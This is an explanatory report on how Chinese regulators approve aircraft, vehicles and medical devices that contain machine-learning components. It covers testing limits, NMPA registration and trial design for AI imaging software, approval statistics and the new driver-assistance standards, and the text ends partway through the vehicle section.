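# How China's Aviation, Vehicle and Medical Device Regulators Certify Machine Learning Components

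## What is being certified, and how Chinese approval works

A regulator certifies an aircraft, road vehicle or medical device by deciding that its design is safe enough to make and sell. The regulator examines the design once, using documents and tests, and the manufacturer may then build any number of units to that design. This decision is generally called type approval, but aviation regulators call it type certification and medical regulators call it registration. In China, the National Medical Products Administration (NMPA) certifies medical devices, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) certifies road vehicles, and the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) certifies aircraft.

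Some of the products these regulators review contain a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A program that marks nodules in lung scans relies on one, and a car that recognises pedestrians in camera images may have several.

A regulator can examine the whole product or the learned component inside it, and the two require different evidence. To assess a car as a whole, the regulator checks whether it stops for pedestrians in the conditions it is sold for, which track tests can partly show without anyone inspecting the software. To assess the component, the regulator would want to know how the manufacturer chose the training images, how often the network misses a pedestrian at dusk, and why that rate should stay the same next winter. A product can be safe even with a mediocre component if something else catches the mistakes,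 such as a radar in a car or a person reading the same medical scan, while a very accurate component doesn't make up for bad product design.

Chinese regulators mostly certify whole products. According to Chambers' *Healthcare* (2026), a guide by Chinese law firms, manufacturers register software that controls or drives a medical device together with that device, not separately. MIIT approves vehicle types and CAAC approves aircraft designs. None of the three regulators issues a certificate for a neural network alone. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has moved further towards assessing the component itself, with a method called learning assurance for showing that a developer trained, tested and implemented a model correctly.

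The distinction nearly disappears for standalone medical software, which a company can register separately, because the learned component is most of the product. Han, Ceross and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Analysis of AI in Medical Device Software in China*, searched the NMPA's public database of some four million entries and found 2,149 registrations of medical software. Only 43 used AI, 32 of them deep learning, and all 43 were standalone programs. The search probably missed AI software built into hardware, because it relied on terms such as "deep learning" and "auxiliary diagnosis", and a scanner maker that uses a network to clean up images has little reason to put either in a database entry. A draft inspection guide from Beijing's drug regulator, *北京市人工智能医疗器械生产质量管理规范检查指南*, defines AI medical devices to include any Class II or III device that contains an AI software component.

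### Why software assurance fits a learned component badly

Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence that a system is safe enough for its stated use. For conventional software, it assumes that a person wrote each line for a reason and that an assessor can look up that reason. The main standard in aviation is DO-178C. Developers who follow it must link every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that exercise it, so that an assessor can follow the links in both directions. They also measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests ran, because code that no test reached may do something the requirements don't call for.

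*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) explains why neither check works well for a neural network. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that a training algorithm adjusts automatically. Nobody can say which requirement a given weight serves, so the weights can't be traced to requirements. Coverage is too easy to achieve for an assessor to learn much from it, because the code that runs a network is simple arithmetic with very little branching. The paper cites a case where one randomly picked input reached 100% code coverage.

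DO-178C has a category for configuration data, but a developer who put the weights there would have to verify all the behaviour that results from them. That is practical for a small table of settings, but Dmitriev and colleagues judge it impossible for a large network.

Dmitriev and colleagues' own approach works only near the bottom of the DO-178C scale, which grades software from Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to Level E, where it has no effect on safety. They treat the trained network as a set of low-level requirements, the detailed specification from which a programmer writes code. The standard has no objectives for low-level requirements at Level D, so the developer does not have to account for the missing trace, even though the network is no better understood. At Level C, the missing trace counts against the developer.

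### The same trouble in one image classifier

A developer might train a network on 20,000 small squares cut from chest CT scans and labelled by radiologists. For each square it is given, the network outputs a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the square is to contain a nodule, and the program flags any square that scores above 0.5.

The requirement "find nodules" is incomplete. The developer needs a network because nobody can write the rule in terms of pixels, so the labelled images stand in for the missing specification, and their labels reflect the radiologists' disagreements. If two radiologists call a 4 mm shadow a nodule and a third calls it a blood vessel, the requirement does not settle who is right, and a tester cannot mark the network's output correct or wrong.

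Suppose that 18,000 of the squares come from three big-city hospitals with new scanners, while the developer's customers are county hospitals with older machines and more patients with tuberculosis scars. The data are then unrepresentative, and the developer may well miss this in testing, because a test set from the same three hospitals has the same shortage of scars.

Even with a fair sample, a model may not generalise, meaning it may perform poorly on data it was not trained on. The network may have memorised particular squares, or learned to rely on a texture that one make of scanner leaves in its images. Testing on images that the developer kept out of training will reveal memorisation, but it will not reveal reliance on the texture if those images came from the same scanner.

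Suppose the network gives a real nodule a score of 0.3 and misses it. The developer can print every weight and multiplication that produced the score and still not know why it was so low. In an ordinary program, an engineer would find the faulty line, correct it and argue that the fault is gone. The usual repair for a network is to train it again with more data, which can change its answers on scans that the old version got right.

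China's 2019 review points for deep-learning decision-support medical device software, *深度学习辅助决策医疗器械软件审评要点*, describe deep learning as essentially a black-box algorithm that relies on massive data and computing power. They direct reviewers to consider data quality control, how well the algorithm generalises, and the risks of clinical use.

### How much testing can prove

If nobody can read the network, heavy testing is the obvious alternative, but a few lines of arithmetic show that there is a limit to what it can establish.

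Let the component fail with some unknown probability p on each trial, and let the trials be independent. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which so clean a run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So n × p ≈ 3, and

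p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is therefore the negative natural logarithm of 0.05, the chance of error the tester accepts. At 99% confidence it would be 4.6. A single failure during the test raises the bound to about 4.7/n at 95% confidence.

If the nodule program misses none of 300 nodules, the result supports at most a claim that its miss rate is below about 1%. Supporting a claim that the rate is below one in a million would take three million nodules without a miss. Aviation engineers commonly aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours in a large airliner. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight.

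The rule also overstates how much a test shows, because real trials are rarely independent. Thirty squares from one patient are much closer to one trial than to thirty. The bound also holds only for the kind of data in the test, so an error-free test on scans from Shanghai is weak evidence of how the component will perform at a county hospital in Gansu. A regulator who wants more assurance than the 3/n bound provides has to look at how the developer built the component and at what the rest of the product does when the component is wrong.

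### Who decides

The NMPA is a national bureau under the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), the general market regulator. The State Council's regulation on medical devices, *医疗器械监督管理条例* (2000, revised December 2024), divides devices into three classes by risk. Class I devices need only a filing, while Class II and III devices need a registration certificate, which lasts five years. The Center for Medical Device Evaluation (CMDE), an affiliate of the NMPA, does the technical review. Developers register Class III devices at the national level, and about 70% of the AI devices that Han and colleagues found were domestic Class III products. The developer of a machine learning diagnostic tool will therefore usually have to convince CMDE rather than a provincial office.

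Responsibility for vehicles is more spread out. MIIT approves the vehicle type. The technical requirements come largely from TC114/SC34, the subcommittee on intelligent and connected vehicles of the national automotive standards committee, which works under MIIT. SAMR and the Standardization Administration of China then issue the standards, and SAMR also handles recalls. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) reports that in August 2026 MIIT, SAMR and the ministries for public security and the environment opened a one-year enforcement campaign that covers, among other things, whether manufacturers have adequately tested their driver-assistance and automated-driving functions. That source is a reference list compiled with the help of language models, and it refers readers to the official texts for anything that matters. A draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law would give the public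 security ministry a larger role by requiring an applicant's vehicle to pass a test of compliance with traffic rules.

CAAC handles most aviation regulation in China. It certifies aircraft designs, and some equipment separately, against the China Civil Aviation Regulations. These government rules are legally binding in their own right, so aircraft developers deal with the national standards system much less often than carmakers do.

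### What binds a developer on paper

The letters before a Chinese standard's number show its legal force. GB alone marks a mandatory national standard, GB/T a recommended one and GB/Z a guidance document. The *Standardization Law of People’s Republic of China* (2017), translated by SESEC, a European standards project in China, prohibits making, selling, importing or supplying a product that fails a mandatory standard. A company that does so faces civil liability, administrative penalties and, in serious cases, prosecution. The state merely "encourages" the use of recommended standards, which may not set lower requirements than mandatory ones.

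Under SAMR's 2020 measures on mandatory national standards (*强制性国家标准管理办法*), a standard can be made mandatory only if it has a designated supervising department that can punish violations under existing laws or rules.

GB/Z documents cover technology that is still too unsettled for a full standard. SESEC's *Revision “Administrative Provisions on National Standardization Guiding Technical Document” Published* explains the April 2025 rules for them. A drafting committee can pass a GB/Z by simple majority, while a national standard needs two-thirds. The committee has twelve months to finish a GB/Z, compared with eighteen for a GB/T and twenty-four for a GB. The cover carries a publication date but no implementation date, because there is nothing to implement. On 10 November 2026, SC34 released six GB/Z drafts on AI in vehicles, including one on developing end-to-end driving models and another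 on testing them.

Ministries also issue standards for their own sectors, with prefixes such as YY for medical devices and QC for vehicles. SAMR's *行业标准管理办法* (2023), the measures on sector standards, makes these standards recommended rather than mandatory unless a law, an administrative regulation or a State Council decision provides otherwise. It also prohibits including licensing or approval conditions in them.

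Review guidelines formally have even less force. CMDE uses them to tell applicants what to submit, and 458 were in place by January 2022. A guideline on digital technology in PET/CT scanners, in the collection NMPA (2022), includes the usual wording that it does not have the force of a regulation and that applicants may use another method that satisfies the law if they support it with detailed research and validation data.

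### How a voluntary text becomes binding

Because of that last condition, the guideline determines what most applications look like, even though it has no legal force. An applicant who follows it submits what the reviewer expects, but one who departs from it must first persuade the same reviewer that the alternative is sound, at its own expense and while its launch is delayed. Few companies will choose that without a strong reason.

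Chinese legal scholars Chen and Liu (2024) argue in *还强制性标准以本来面目* that following a voluntary GB/T standard becomes a legal duty once a law or government rule cites it. Their example is a 2007 information security rule that told operators to build their systems according to a list of standards, most of them voluntary. In their view, no standard is binding by itself, whatever its prefix. The obligation always comes from a law that points to the standard, which for mandatory GB standards is the Standardization Law. They are arguing against the Supreme People's Court, which in 2020 treated a mandatory standard as having the effect of an administrative regulation.

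Approval can have the same effect even when no law cites the standard. YY/T 1833 is the recommended series on AI medical devices, and its second part covers dataset quality, according to *行业标准《人工智能医疗器械 质量要求和评价 第2部分: 数据集通用要求》解析*. If the maker of the nodule program writes a test method from the series into the technical requirements it registers with the NMPA, the method becomes part of what the NMPA approves. According to Chambers, a company that finds its device does not meet its registered technical requirements must stop production and recall what it has sold, just as it would if the device failed a mandatory standard.

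In the vehicle sector, GB 44721-2026, the mandatory standard for automated driving that takes effect in July 2027, relies on three recommended standards for third-party testing, which cover track, road and simulation tests. Carmakers are generally free to ignore recommended standards, but they will find that hard when the laboratory testing their car for approval uses these three. Permits and procurement rules can make even an industry association's standard compulsory for anyone who wants the permit or contract.

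A company can also bind itself to a standard that is only recommended. The Standardization Law requires companies to disclose which standards they follow, and a company is liable if its product falls short of a standard it has disclosed.

The three sectors differ most in how directly their texts deal with machine learning:

| Sector | What the regulator approves | Who decides | Text that speaks directly of machine learning |
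|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | A device, including any software inside it, or a standalone program | NMPA, after CMDE's technical review; provincial regulators for domestic Class II devices | CMDE's guideline on AI medical devices (not legally binding) and the YY/T 1833 series (recommended) |
| Road vehicles | A vehicle type, including its driving system | MIIT, with SAMR responsible for issuing standards and for recalls | Six GB/Z drafts, open for comment until 10 December 2026 (guidance only) |
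| Aircraft | An aircraft design, and some equipment separately | CAAC | None among the general airworthiness regulations; CAAC can write a special condition, a requirement for one design with a new feature |

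## Registering a medical device that contains a learned model

The developer of the nodule program first finds out which class its product belongs to. The class determines who reviews the application and largely determines whether the developer has to run a clinical trial.

### Class II or Class III

The NMPA issued its guideline on classifying AI medical software, *人工智能医用软件产品分类界定指导原则*, in July 2021. It covers standalone software that applies AI to medical device data for a medical purpose (Mok 2021, *National Medical Products Administration, Guiding Principles for Classifying and Defining Artificial Intelligence*). Medical device data are objective readings that a device produces for medical use. Han and colleagues list CT images, heart traces and pathology images as examples. A program that works only from what patients type about their symptoms does not process such data, so the NMPA does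 not treat it as a medical device.

The class then depends on what the software is for and how mature its algorithm is. An algorithm counts as immature if it is not yet on the market or has not been sufficiently proved safe and effective in medical use. Software with an immature algorithm goes into Class III if it supports clinical decisions and into Class II if it does not (Zhang and Yan, 2026, *Approval of AI-Based Medical Devices in China From 2020 to 2025*). Software with a mature algorithm is classified under the ordinary device catalogue.

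The nodule program is a Class III device because it shows a doctor where to look for disease. The developer could apply for Class II with a tool that only measured nodules the doctor had outlined, perhaps using much of the same network. A provincial regulator would then handle the application, and the developer could probably avoid a clinical trial.

Maturity is an odd basis for classification because it depends more on an algorithm's track record than on its accuracy. A new network that is more accurate than every approved one still starts out as immature. The guideline also sets no numerical threshold for sufficient evidence. An industry paper, APACMed's *基于 IMDRF 视角下的中国医疗器械软件分类的政策建议* (2022), uses the International Medical Device Regulators Forum's scheme as its reference. That scheme classifies software by how serious the patient's condition is and how much the medical decision depends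 on the software. The Chinese rule for immature algorithms doesn't consider seriousness, so software that looks for broken ribs is in the same class as software that looks for bleeding in the brain.

### What the file must show about the data

CMDE first set out what an application should contain in its 2019 review points on deep learning for decision support. Developers of other AI software could also follow the points that applied to their products. In March 2022 CMDE issued a general guideline for AI devices, *人工智能医疗器械注册审查指导原则*, which also covers AI software built into hardware. It was one of a set of three digital-health guidelines described in *Digital Health Alert* (2022) by Cisema, a consultancy that helps foreign manufacturers register products in China. The 2022 guideline keeps much of the 2019 text's detail and has developers account for their work in the same order, from requirements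 through data and algorithm design to verification and validation.

The developer first identifies how the software could harm a patient. A false negative delays treatment, which matters most when a disease progresses quickly, and a false positive leads to unnecessary scans or surgery. The developer then has to define the software's task more narrowly than "find nodules". For a lung nodule program, that means stating the range of nodule sizes it can detect, the CT makers and slice thicknesses it accepts, whether it works on contrast scans, and whether it is for health check-ups or hospital patients. These limits define the population that the data must represent.

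Under the 2019 review points, data should come from as many representative hospitals as possible, in different regions and at different levels of the health system, and from scanners with different settings. The developer must list the compatible scanners by make and model, or supply evidence that the scanner doesn't matter.

The hospital then removes patients' identities from the images and hands them over as a raw database. The developer cleans and processes them into a basic database, which experts label to produce an annotated database. For the basic and annotated databases, the developer has to report the number of samples and how they divide by disease type, patient group, hospital and scanner. If a developer claimed that its product suits county hospitals but took most of its images from three big-city hospitals, a reviewer would see the mismatch in these figures.

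The developer must explain how it chose, trained and examined the annotators who label the data. The exam must measure repeatability, meaning whether one person gives the same answer twice, and reproducibility, meaning whether different people agree. The developer must also name the clinical guidelines the annotators followed and say who settles disagreements. The Beijing regulator's draft inspection guide adds that annotators, reviewers and arbitrators must be different people, with records of their training. When radiologists disagree about a 4 mm shadow, these rules ensure that a qualified person decides and that an inspector can find out who it was, but not that the decision is right.

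The developer then divides the annotated data into a training set, a test set and, if it needs one, a tuning set for adjusting settings such as the learning rate. Machine learning engineers usually call the tuning set a validation set. CMDE renamed it because "validation" already means something else in device regulation.

The three sets must not share any samples. The training set should be balanced so that the network sees enough of the rare cases, while the other two should match what doctors see in practice. A developer with too few images of faint, cloudy nodules may add flipped and rotated copies to the training set, but must then include a table showing how this changed the mix of cases. CMDE advises against doing the same to the test set, because rotated copies of one nodule would be counted as separate cases.

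The 2019 text bans overlap between samples but is loose about what counts as a sample, which can be a whole scan, a single image or a region of an image. If a region counts, a developer can train a network on one part of a patient's scan and test it on the neighbouring part, which contains nearly the same data, without breaking the rule. A careful developer keeps all of a patient's data in the same set, and a reviewer ought to ask whether this was done.

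### What it must show about the algorithm

The developer describes the network's number of layers and parameters, its software framework and where its design came from. It also supplies a curve of performance against the amount of training data. If the curve is still rising steeply at the largest amount of data, the developer did not use enough. A developer that starts from a network trained by someone else must also summarise how that network's data were assembled and how the network was tested.

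The 2019 review points require performance results on the test set for false negatives, false positives, repeatability, reproducibility and robustness. The developer must also analyse which factors affect these results, such as the scanner, its settings, the mix of diseases and the features of the lesion.

CMDE presents this last analysis as a way to make the algorithm more interpretable, though the improvement is modest. The developer of the nodule program might report that sensitivity falls from 93% to 81% when slices are thicker than 2 mm, and a reviewer could respond by restricting the product to thin slices. Neither would know why the network performs worse on thick ones. That may be enough for an approval decision, provided the developer tested the factor that matters. For example, the analysis will not show the effect of a texture left in images by one make of scanner unless the developer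 compares makes.

Under the 2022 guideline, the developer gathers all this into an algorithm research report, which also covers risk management and includes a traceability table linking the algorithm's requirements to its design, source code, tests and risk controls. The table resembles the DO-178C links in aviation, but the developer needs to trace source code only to the names of software units. For example, the table might link "detect nodules of 4 mm and above" to a module called "detector" and to test 17. The table doesn't cover the weights, so the difficulty that Dmitriev and colleagues described for aircraft software doesn't arise. CMDE relies on evidence about data and performance where an aviation assessor would want a link to the requirement.

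The user instructions for a deep-learning decision-support product must summarise the training set, training results, test set and clinical evaluation. If the summary is detailed enough, a radiologist in Gansu could in principle check how much of the data came from hospitals like their own.

### Test sets the developer has never seen

A developer that keeps its own test set can test the network, adjust it and test again until the score looks good, which in effect turns the test set into training data. The 2019 review points therefore allow developers to validate a product on a third-party test database and set conditions for doing so.

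The body that builds the database should include a leading clinical institution in the field. It must calculate the sample size statistically. The database must match the real distribution of the disease and exclude images added through data augmentation. The data must come from several hospitals and may include some adversarial samples, which are inputs designed to make the algorithm fail.

The database must also stay closed. It should hold far more data than any single test uses, each test should use a fresh random sample, and the operator should regularly replace part of the collection. CMDE does not accept public datasets for this purpose because any developer could have trained on them, but it lets developers report results on public data as part of their performance evaluation.

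### The clinical trial

A test set measures how well the software performs alone. In use, a doctor decides which of the software's marks to accept, and the marks may help or distract the doctor. CMDE's November 2023 guideline on AI-assisted detection, *人工智能辅助检测医疗器械（软件）临床评价注册审查指导原则*, therefore generally calls for a controlled trial that compares doctors using the software with doctors working without it.

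The 2019 review points preferred a trial showing that the software was no worse than a similar product or the clinical reference standard, and treated a comparison of doctors with and without the software as a fallback. The 2023 guideline instead calls for a design that shows overall superiority. A detection product must make doctors better at finding the disease, for example by raising their sensitivity without an unacceptable loss of specificity (the share of healthy patients they correctly clear).

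For lung nodules, the guideline describes a multi-reader, multi-case trial:

1. The developer picks a period and a set of hospitals and collects every eligible scan from them in sequence, so that nobody can choose flattering cases. Existing scans are acceptable, but none may come from the data used to develop the product or an earlier version of it.
2. A panel of senior doctors, separate from the doctors in the trial, marks where the nodules are. The developer has to state how many experts sat on the panel, what they could see and how they resolved disagreements.
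3. The organisers divide the trial doctors at random into two groups. One reads all the scans with the software and the other reads them all without it.
4. After a break long enough for the doctors to forget the scans, typically four to six weeks, the groups swap.
5. A doctor's mark usually counts as a hit if its centre falls inside the panel's outline, or if the two outlines overlap by more than a proportion that the developer has justified.

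The doctors who act as readers in the trial should resemble the product's eventual users. They should come from a mix of hospitals and experience levels, and receive the same training customers will get. Otherwise the trial measures results with doctors who are better prepared than the product's actual users.

This design doesn't suit colonoscopy, where the software marks polyps on live video and the doctor steers the camera in response. For colonoscopy, the guideline describes a trial in which each patient is examined twice in one session, once with the software and once without, in random order. The trial compares the number of polyps found in the first pass with the total found in both.

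### How many cases are enough

Suppose the nodule program's developer wants to show that the software alone finds more than 85% of nodules, and expects the true figure to be 90%. It sets the one-sided error rate α at 0.025, which is the chance of passing a program whose true sensitivity is only 85%. It sets the power at 80%, which is the chance that a program with 90% sensitivity will pass. The usual formula for the number of positive cases is

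n = [z₁₋α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₁₋β √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ is the sensitivity to beat, p₁ the sensitivity expected, and β one minus the power. The two z values come from the normal distribution and are 1.960 and 0.842. So

n = [1.960 × 0.357 + 0.842 × 0.300]² / 0.05² = 0.907 / 0.0025 ≈ 363.

To pass, the program has to find at least 322 of the 363 nodules. The number of positive cases required depends heavily on how far the program's sensitivity exceeds 85%. If the true sensitivity is 88%, the developer needs about 1,050 positive cases for the same chance of success. A developer that had planned for only 363 would probably fail, even though its program's sensitivity really is above 85%.

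The 363 cases are all positive. If one scan in ten contained a nodule, and none contained more than one, the developer would need about 3,600 consecutive scans, all labeled by experts.

The worked example in the 2023 guideline needs far fewer patients because it addresses a different question, whether the software helps doctors read scans more accurately. Twelve doctors read every scan both with and without the software, so each doctor serves as their own comparison. If the software raises sensitivity by 6.9 percentage points, the trial needs 116 nodules, or 58 patients with two nodules each. Testing specificity requires another 157 patients without nodules, for a total of 215 patients.

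CMDE's example assumes that doctors' specificity will fall by 5.5 percentage points when they use the software, and treats the fall as acceptable if the trial can show that it is smaller than 10 points. Among 1,000 healthy people, a 5.5-point fall means 55 more false alarms. The numbers are only an illustration, but they indicate that CMDE is prepared to consider some loss of specificity in exchange for finding more nodules.

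The example then raises the sample size to 228 patients to allow for losing 5% of cases to dropout and another 5% to exclusion, but 228 is enough for only one of these losses. Covering both would take about 240.

### What the number can hide

A developer can reach 363 positives faster by enriching the sample with a higher share of diseased patients than a hospital would normally see. Enrichment is legitimate, and the 2023 guideline recommends it for difficult subtypes where necessary. Sensitivity and specificity are the guideline's preferred main measures because the share of diseased patients affects them less.

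The share of patients who have the disease strongly affects how far a doctor can trust a positive result. Suppose a program that detects nodules has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. If half the patients in the trial have nodules, nine out of ten patients it flags will have one. If only 2% of patients in a screening programme have nodules, the program will flag 18 patients correctly and 98 wrongly for every 1,000 screened, so fewer than one flag in six will be correct.

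Enrichment can also inflate sensitivity if the added cases are easy. If the program finds 95% of large nodules and 75% of small ones, its sensitivity will be 90% in a trial where three-quarters of the nodules are large. In a population where half the nodules are small, its sensitivity will be 85%, the level it was supposed to beat.

If all 363 nodules come from one hospital, the formula gives the same answer and the confidence interval is just as narrow. But the trial can't show how much performance varies between hospitals, even with another thousand cases from the same one. The 2019 review points therefore call for many trial sites that are widely spread and differ from the main sources of the training data.

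Several nodules in one patient cause a milder version of the same problem. If the 363 nodules came from 121 patients with three each, and results within a patient had a correlation of 0.3, they would provide about as much information as 227 independent nodules. CMDE's colonoscopy example does not seem to adjust for this. It requires about 234 patients before dropout, which matches the number of polyps needed divided by an average of 2.5 per patient, a calculation that treats each polyp as independent.

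### The standards behind the guidelines

CMDE's guidelines describe what a developer should document, and the YY/T 1833 series of standards provides definitions and methods for doing so. The standards unit responsible for the series is based at the National Institutes for Food and Drug Control (NIFDC), the state laboratory that also tests devices.

The series began in 2022 with parts on terminology and datasets. According to the published explanation of the dataset standard, this second part covers the documents that should accompany a dataset, the qualities the dataset should have, and ways to evaluate both. The standard places these duties on the dataset's maker, which may be a hospital rather than the device company.

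The third part covers annotation. 郝, 王 and 李 (2023), all at NIFDC, argue in *行业标准《人工智能医疗器械 质量要求和评价 第3部分：数据标注通用要求》解析* that consistent annotation determines the accuracy of the reference standard, and so affects the quality of both the dataset and the product. An overview by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, also lists a method for evaluating how well software reads lung CT images, so the nodule program has its own test method.

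China is now moving from sector standards for AI medical devices to national ones. On 30 July 2026, SAMR and the Standardization Administration published GB/T 47941.1-2026, the first national standard specifically for them, which takes effect on 1 August 2027. Cisema's *China Releases First National Standard for Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices* describes it as a unified baseline for development, testing and registration that replaces references such as YY/T 1833.1.

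That description overstates the role of the standard, which is a list of definitions. Defining terms such as "robustness" and "test data" helps foreign companies and Chinese laboratories avoid disputes over what they mean, but the standard does not set how robust a product must be. Later parts may matter more. According to Cisema, drafters are working on datasets, annotation, algorithm traceability, pre-trained models, synthetic data and checks at installation.

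### What the NMPA has approved

Zhang and Yan compiled the fullest record of approvals, from the first in 2020 to 30 June 2025. They searched a commercial database, Drugdataexpy, for five terms, including "deep learning" and "algorithm", in the fields for a product's composition and intended use. They read the descriptions to remove products that were not AI devices, then searched again by product name to find the same kind of device from other companies. They dropped routine renewals but kept approvals of major changes, so a product that gained a new AI function may appear more than once.

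They found 154 approvals. The annual number rose from 9 in 2020 to 45 in 2024, with 20 more in the first half of 2025. They had already counted 89 by the end of 2023, about twice the 43 devices that Han and colleagues found in a narrower search of data from August 2024.

Of the 154 approved products, 143 (92.9%) use deep learning and 106 (68.8%) are for radiology. CT alone is the data source for 96. The most common product is the lung nodule detector, with 14 approvals, so the developer in the running example would be entering a crowded market. All 154 products are for use by health professionals only.

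Class III makes up 123 of the approvals. The class a product falls into almost settles the kind of clinical evidence behind it:

| Main clinical evidence | Class III (123) | Class II (31) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical trial | 116 | 2 |
| Comparison with a similar product | 5 | 8 |
| Exempt from clinical evaluation | 2 | 21 |

The share of Class II products has grown, from none in 2020 and 2021 to 3 of 26 in 2022 and 7 of 20 in the first half of 2025. Companies may be building more measuring tools, or the NMPA may be treating more algorithms as mature. The counts are consistent with either explanation. Detection software remains in Class III under the 2023 guideline.

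The NMPA gives a few developers faster or closer attention. Nineteen of the Class III products used its innovation route, which requires a new technical mechanism with significant clinical value and a Chinese patent or the right to use one. Two more went through priority review and two through emergency approval.

AI remains a small part of what the NMPA handles. *Medical Devices Regulation update in China* (Gao, 2025), a presentation by an official in the agency's registration department, gives a total of 25,686 Class III certificates at the end of August 2025. The 123 AI approvals come to about half a percent of that.

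### Treatment devices and large models

The 15 product types with at least three approvals in Zhang and Yan's record all detect, measure, triage or process images and signals, and none plans or delivers treatment. The rules do cover software used in treatment. The 2023 guideline counts automatic surgical planning as decision support, and NMPA naming rules cited by Han and colleagues include a name for AI software that outlines tumours and organs for radiotherapy. A doctor can check such an outline before radiation begins, much as a radiologist checks a suspected nodule.

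An official call for projects, *2025 年人工智能医疗器械创新任务揭榜挂帅申报指南*, invited companies to develop surgical robots, digital therapies and life-support devices that use large models or embodied AI, as well as diagnostic products built on large models and agents. Entries had to be the first of their kind in China or fundamentally better than products on sale, and safe and effective enough for clinical use. A company selected under the call would still need a registration certificate.

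Large models are hard to document under the current registration rules. The 2019 review points require each software function to have its own requirements, data, design and validation. This is manageable for a program that finds nodules, but a model that comments on forty findings in a chest scan would need forty such packages, and there may not be enough positive cases for the rare findings. A company that builds on another firm's pre-trained model must also summarise how that firm assembled its data, which the firm may refuse to disclose. If the model can word its answer to the same input differently each time, the developer must explain what repeatability means for it.

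A chatbot that discusses symptoms without processing medical device data falls outside the 2021 definition, even if patients take its advice seriously. It becomes a medical device if its maker adds a function that reads the patient's CT images for a medical purpose.

Zhang and Yan classify algorithms only as deep learning, classical machine learning or undisclosed, so their categories would not distinguish a large language model from other deep learning or undisclosed algorithms.

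### Where applications run into trouble

A developer can easily fix some weaknesses during review, such as a missing description of the annotation software, but others result from decisions made years earlier. If the developer trained the model on data from every major hospital that would work with it, it may have no independent sites left for a trial. If it lost track of which patients supplied which images, it can't prove that the test set is separate. If it claims that the product works on any CT scanner but has data from only two makes, it will have to narrow the claim or collect more data.

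Reviewers can also rerun the statistics. A 2021 guideline on trial data, *医疗器械临床试验数据递交要求注册审查指导原则*, requires the applicant to supply the original database, the analysis database and the program code. A reviewer must be able to reproduce the trial report's results from the original data. A company that corrected labels by hand halfway through and kept no record would fail that check.

Applicants have little room for a second attempt within one application. Under China's 2021 registration measures, they have a year to answer a request for supplementary material and must do so in a single submission. That is enough time to reanalyse data, but tight for recruiting new hospitals, labelling their scans and repeating a trial with a washout period.

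Applicants still complain that they can't foresee what reviewers will want. Chang-Hong Whitney, who runs a consulting firm, says in *China a great AI med-tech market, but premarket review unpredictable* (McCarty, 2025) that premarket review is still somewhat unpredictable, although McCarty judged the NMPA arguably more active than many regulators in issuing AI guidance. This is one consultant's view, and consultants see the difficult cases. The European Chamber, which represents European companies in China, was more positive. It credited the March 2022 guidelines with making registration of high-end devices much smoother, but complained of delays to software updates.

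The complaint is plausible because the general guideline requires enough data, sufficient diversity and a justified margin, but leaves the reviewer to decide what is enough. CMDE has responded by writing narrower documents. In July 2023 it released four on particular products, which Cisema lists as one on ultrasound software that streamlines workflow, two on software that analyses pathology images and one on software for blood-cell analysis. The detection guideline, with its worked sample sizes, followed that November. In 2025 the NMPA announced ten measures to support high-end devices, including AI. According to Gao's summary, the measures include clearer review requirements and better channels for consulting reviewers and experts.

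CMDE's drafting plan of 24 April 2026 lists the next round of guidelines. According to Cisema's *CMDE Unveils 2026–2027 Roadmap for Medical Device Registration Guidelines* (2026), the plan contains 275 projects, three of which concern AI in Class III devices. One revises the 2022 guideline. The other two are new clinical evaluation guidelines, one for AI that assists diagnosis and one for AI that handles several conditions at once.

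The 2023 guideline covers software that marks a possible nodule. The product types it excludes include software that judges whether the nodule is malignant and products that detect and classify nodules, fluid and rib fractures together. Developers of these products may use the parts of the guideline that apply. Until CMDE finishes the new guidelines, they must decide for themselves how to combine a sample size for nodules with one for fractures, and persuade the reviewer that their method is right.

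## Getting driver assistance and automated driving approved

A carmaker's route to approval depends on how the driver and the system divide the driving. At Level 2, the car can steer, brake and accelerate by itself, but the driver must supervise it the whole time. At Level 3, the system does all the driving within its operational design domain, the stated conditions in which it is meant to work, and the driver must take over when the system issues a takeover request. A Level 4 system must be able to bring the car to a safe stop without the driver taking over.

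China's standards for how these systems should drive were only recommended until the summer of 2026, when SAMR and the Standardization Administration issued two mandatory ones, which MIIT had organised. GB 47955-2026 covers Level 2 from 1 January 2027, and GB 44721-2026 covers Levels 3 and 4 from 1 July 2027. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, on 20 October MIIT opened consultation on two more mandatory standards, one for assisted parking and one for automated parking.

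### Driver assistance under GB 47955-2026

Driver assistance reached most new cars before any mandatory standard for it existed. Shenzhen's transport bureau put Level 2 penetration at 55.7% in 2024 and said the functions were spreading from expensive models to cheaper ones. By 2026, 70% of new passenger cars had combined driver assistance, according to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles* (2026). More than 30% had the most advanced kind, which follows a navigation route.

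A car using driver assistance can crash because the system reaches its limits or because the driver misuses it. The best-known crash of the period killed three people in a Xiaomi SU7 on an expressway in Anhui in March 2025, while the committee was drafting. MIIT had launched the project the year before, so the crash can't have prompted it.

The two causes need different remedies. If a car fails to detect a lorry parked across its lane, the manufacturer has to improve the car's perception or restrict the roads on which the system will switch on. If the driver is watching a film instead of the road, the car has to detect that.

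GB 47955-2026 sets separate requirements for three types of system. A basic single-lane system keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead. A basic multi-lane system can also change lanes. A navigation-assisted system follows a route, so it may have to merge, take slip roads and, in some cars, cross city junctions. The September 2025 consultation draft already had a separate chapter for navigation systems. That makes sense, because when a system handles more manoeuvres, the assessor has more situations to sample and the driver has more reason to stop watching.

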